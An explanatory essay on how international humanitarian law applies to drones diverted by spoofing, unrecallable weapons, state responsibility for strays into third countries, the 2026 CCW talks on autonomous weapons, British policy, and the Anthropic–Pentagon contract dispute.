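The protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. Suppose a drone lands within 10 metres of its target in clear conditions but up to 5 km away under spoofing. Reviewers who looked only at its accuracy in clear conditions might approve it for use in a city, but if they also considered its accuracy under spoofing, they might restrict it to isolated targets or require another means of navigation.

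States don't have to publish their reviews, so it is hard to know whether reviewers ask such questions. Reviewers may also have little time. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. If a spoofing transmitter counts as such a weapon, lawyers would have to consider where the drones it diverts will come down within the same 10 days.

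### Can a weapon that nobody can recall obey Article 57?

Article 57 of the protocol requires attackers to take precautions. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

One view is that this duty binds only people who can cancel the attack. Britain took this position when it ratified the protocol in 1998, declaring that the duty extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. The ICRC's study of customary law also describes a duty to do everything *feasible* to cancel. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, yet states have never treated shells as unlawful for that reason. On this view, an officer whose drone has no receiver does nothing wrong by failing to recall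 it.

But the army created this inability itself. Article 57 also requires all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons, so an army can't escape its duties just by removing the radio. A shell lands within a minute or two, which leaves little time for anything to change, but a drone that flies for five and a half hours leaves much more. If a unit has one version with a working recall receiver and one without, the commander would need a good reason to choose the one without. Heavy jamming that made recall useless could be such a reason, but fear of hacking would be a weaker one if the receiver could only call off the attack.

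This reply also applies only to weapons the commander has. Most lawyers think the law does not oblige a state to buy precision weapons, and the same reasoning would let a state that owns only unrecallable drones use them, though it would have to take more care. Such a drone could reasonably target an isolated ammunition dump that a reconnaissance team has watched until launch, but probably not a fuel depot on a road full of refugees, since the people near the depot could change completely during the flight.

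A weapon that nobody can recall can comply with Article 57, but the longer it flies, the fewer targets it can lawfully be used against. A commander also can't avoid the duty to cancel an attack by making sure that no information requiring cancellation arrives. Article 57 separately requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations.

### When a diverted drone kills people in a third country

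Suppose country A launches a drone at an oil port in country B. The port supplies B's army and is a lawful target. B sends the drone false satellite navigation signals. The drone crosses into country C, which is not in the war, and kills three people in a block of flats.

Country A's commander has probably not committed a war crime, because the crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and the commander aimed at a port. A may still be responsible as a state. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for conduct that breaches its international obligations, and some obligations do not depend on fault. C could argue that A's drone violated C's airspace, whatever A intended.

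State A might plead *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that made it materially impossible to comply. But a state cannot use this defence if it took on the risk. The defence would be plausible for the first stray drone but much weaker by the tenth, which matters to Ukraine after the incidents in the Baltic states. By then, A would have to show what it had done to prevent another accident, such as moving the route away from the border or programming the drone to disarm itself when its sensors disagreed.

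**Country B.** B may defend its port, but it has to consider where the drone will go. Lawyers could disagree about whether spoofing is an "attack". The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. B sent only radio signals, but they helped determine where A's explosive went off. Many lawyers judge cyber operations by their violent effects, and by that test B may have carried out an attack with A's weapon. Even if it did not, the duty of constant care applies to B's military operations.

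How much B must do depends on what it knows and can control. Suppose its operators can shift a missile 5 km west, where they think it has a 2% chance of killing anyone, or 5 km east towards a suburb, where the chance is 60%. If both shifts would save the target, B must shift it west. If the target is an airbase and only the eastern shift would save it, B must compare the expected civilian deaths with the military advantage of saving the base. Operators of Ukraine's Lima network often can't make this comparison, because they don't know the missile's target. They can still record where diverted weapons land, stop using shifts that endanger towns, and warn the neighbours.

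The comparison is harder if the missile is heading for a block of flats in B, because saving civilians is not a military advantage in the ordinary sense. Suppose the missile would kill about 40 people there and a diversion would kill about 2 elsewhere. Most people would probably divert it, but counting lives may not settle the legal question. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, holding that the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers to save others. That ruling did not deal with war, and shooting down an airliner would certainly kill its passengers, whereas diverting a missile puts the people near its new path at risk.

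B's position would be far worse if it sent the drone to C on purpose. B would have violated C's sovereignty, and an operator who deliberately steered the drone at civilians could be guilty of a war crime. The same would be true if B's hackers had changed the target file before launch, since they would have chosen where the drone hit.

**The designer.** Victims would probably find it hardest to hold the drone's maker responsible. After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of some of the dead sued the United States and companies that built the ship's Aegis air-defence system. An American appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because US law bars suits over the military's combat activities in wartime. American contractors also have a defence against claims about a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them,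 and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. A company that hid a known back door could not rely on that defence. A, as the customer, might also have a claim under its contract.

C could claim against both A and B but could not recover more than its total loss. The wider war may affect who pays. The UN commission that compensated victims of Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait accepted claims for damage caused by either side's military operations, so Iraq had to pay for some of what its opponents destroyed. Under that approach, Russia would owe compensation both for Ukrainian drones that its jammers send into Estonia and for Russian missiles that Lima sends into a village. But that was a special arrangement imposed by the Security Council, and Russia could veto another.

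A similar political judgement followed an explosion that killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów in November 2022. Polish and NATO officials thought a Ukrainian air-defence missile, fired in defence against a Russian attack, had probably gone astray. No court examined the case, but NATO's secretary general said the explosion was not Ukraine's fault and that Russia bore ultimate responsibility.

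C also needs to know whether it may respond with force. In 2003 the International Court of Justice considered a missile that had hit an American-flagged tanker in Kuwaiti waters in 1987. The court noted that the missile was fired from more than 100 km away and so could not have been aimed at that particular ship, and it found that the United States had not proved an armed attack on itself. A drone that reached C by accident would be an equally poor basis for responding with force.

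In practice C might have to rely on a voluntary payment, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, it paid $4.5 million for the dead and injured, but said that the payment was voluntary and that it was not admitting legal liability.

### The text of September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than a decade. In 2023 they asked the expert group to write the elements of a possible agreement "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would be binding, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) explains. According to a UN transcript, the group's Dutch chair told a later meeting that the group had adopted its final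 report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) critically summarises the report from the talks. That report characterises lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on weapons that can't comply. But Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and it covers only the law of armed conflict instead of all international law.

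UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* reports, citing The Washington Post, that the negotiators also dropped a requirement that a person verify a target identified by AI before a strike. In a fuller summary, the Ukrainian news site Glavcom reports that the two delegations spent about 15 hours on their changes in a closed session on the last day. Each brought around ten lawyers, twice as many as other countries, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The Post's account comes from three unnamed people who knew about the session.

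Several of the deleted words are relevant to hijacking. Engineers have to add most protection against tampering during design and development. A reliability requirement might have covered performance under spoofing, and traceability would have helped investigators find out whether a weapon received bad orders or false measurements. The deletions do not make an unreliable weapon lawful, because the duties in Additional Protocol I still bind its parties. But they leave less specific language for a future treaty to build on.

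Even the deleted parts might not have applied to a fixed-target drone. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the same expert group, described the weapons as able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, but a person has already selected the target of a drone sent to one fuel tank. If a treaty kept that wording, general law would still govern most cases of redirecting such a drone.

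### The review conference in November

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, and around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision.

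The talks ran into the early hours of 21 November. The conference's president said members agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", Yeni Şafak reports. The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. The group must address how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and may also propose other measures.

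Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. But the mandate does little to resolve the disagreement, because the states that refused to negotiate a treaty can also refuse to adopt one in 2028.

Supporters could take the matter to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. In October, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for an instrument on autonomous weapons. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons came from talks the Assembly started in this way, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. A treaty without the main military powers might still influence them. Richard Lennane, an adviser to the ICRC, said that global treaties had changed how countries use chemical and biological weapons and landmines, according to Glavcom. But Finland, Poland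 and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty banning landmines, citing the threat from Russia.

### The arguments over binding rules

Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law is too general and that armies are introducing autonomous weapons faster than diplomats can respond. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warns of indiscriminate attacks and weaker accountability, and says rules will be harder to agree on once militaries depend on the technology. The UN human rights office fears that armed groups and criminals could obtain weapons that target people. LB.ua lists Ukraine, which uses many AI-guided drones, among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol.

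Opponents say the law of armed conflict already applies and is adequate. In a UN transcript, Turkey's delegate says references to human control in the expert group's text create no new legal standards and do not mean that a person must directly control a weapon at every stage. Turkey also doesn't want the text to become a step towards a binding treaty. Military advantage is probably another reason for opposition, since a state that expects to lead in these weapons gains less from limits on them.

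Opponents of a new treaty are right that a badly aimed attack is already illegal. But two governments can accept the same general duty and disagree about whether a given drone is reliable enough to meet it. Specific rules, such as a maximum time between the last check of a target and the strike, would make violations easier to identify. They would also become outdated sooner and would need some method of inspection, because an inspector can't tell from a drone's airframe what its software will do.

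The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts all others, according to Anews. The restrictions it has recommended since 2021 include limits on the type of target, the area and the duration of use, and supervision that lets people intervene and switch the weapon off in time. In effect, many autonomous weapons would have to be recallable. This would not apply to a fixed-target drone, which the ICRC does not count as autonomous, even though its commander may have just as much need to call it back.

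### Must a British officer choose each target?

British policy leaves more room for judgement. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but it does not require a person to choose every target. In some cases people can control a weapon by setting limits before it starts, and the ministry warned that constant supervision could get in the way. Its example was a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles, where the defences may have to fire faster than a sailor can react.

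A House of Lords committee examined British policy in its 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*. The committee was surprised that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon and recommended that it adopt one. The government declined. Without a definition, critics can't easily tell what ministers mean when they say Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any.

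The ship's defence is a strong case for letting software select targets, because the threat is obvious and there are only a few seconds to respond. The same reasoning applies poorly to a drone that searches a town for several hours, because a commander usually has time to choose a particular target or to have someone approve the software's choice, unless jamming cuts the link. Requiring a person to choose each target would stop such a drone from choosing the wrong truck, but an enemy could still divert a drone whose target an officer had chosen carefully.

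### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Private contracts can also restrict how an army uses software. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic asked for assurances in its Pentagon contract that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful. Anthropic sued after Trump tried to make every federal agency stop using its chatbot, Claude, and Hegseth moved to classify the firm as a supply chain risk, a label intended to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging national security systems.

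Each side had a reasonable argument. A supplier may know better than its customer where the software is unreliable, and companies can normally decide what they sell. But voters can't remove a company that sets military policy through its contracts. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, said at the Senate hearing in May that a private company should not decide the rules and that Congress should set its own limits.

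Anthropic's condition, a ban on fully autonomous weapons, would not have covered every use of software to choose targets. Glavcom, citing The Washington Post, says that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If people approved those targets and loaded their coordinates into missiles, the missiles were fixed-target weapons, and the ban would not have applied.

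Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. This makes sense as a defence against tampering, because an enemy who broke into the maker's computers could misuse any remote access the maker had kept. It would also prevent a company from switching off its software if the military broke the contract. The company would have to find out about the violation, possibly from classified records, and then persuade a court to act.
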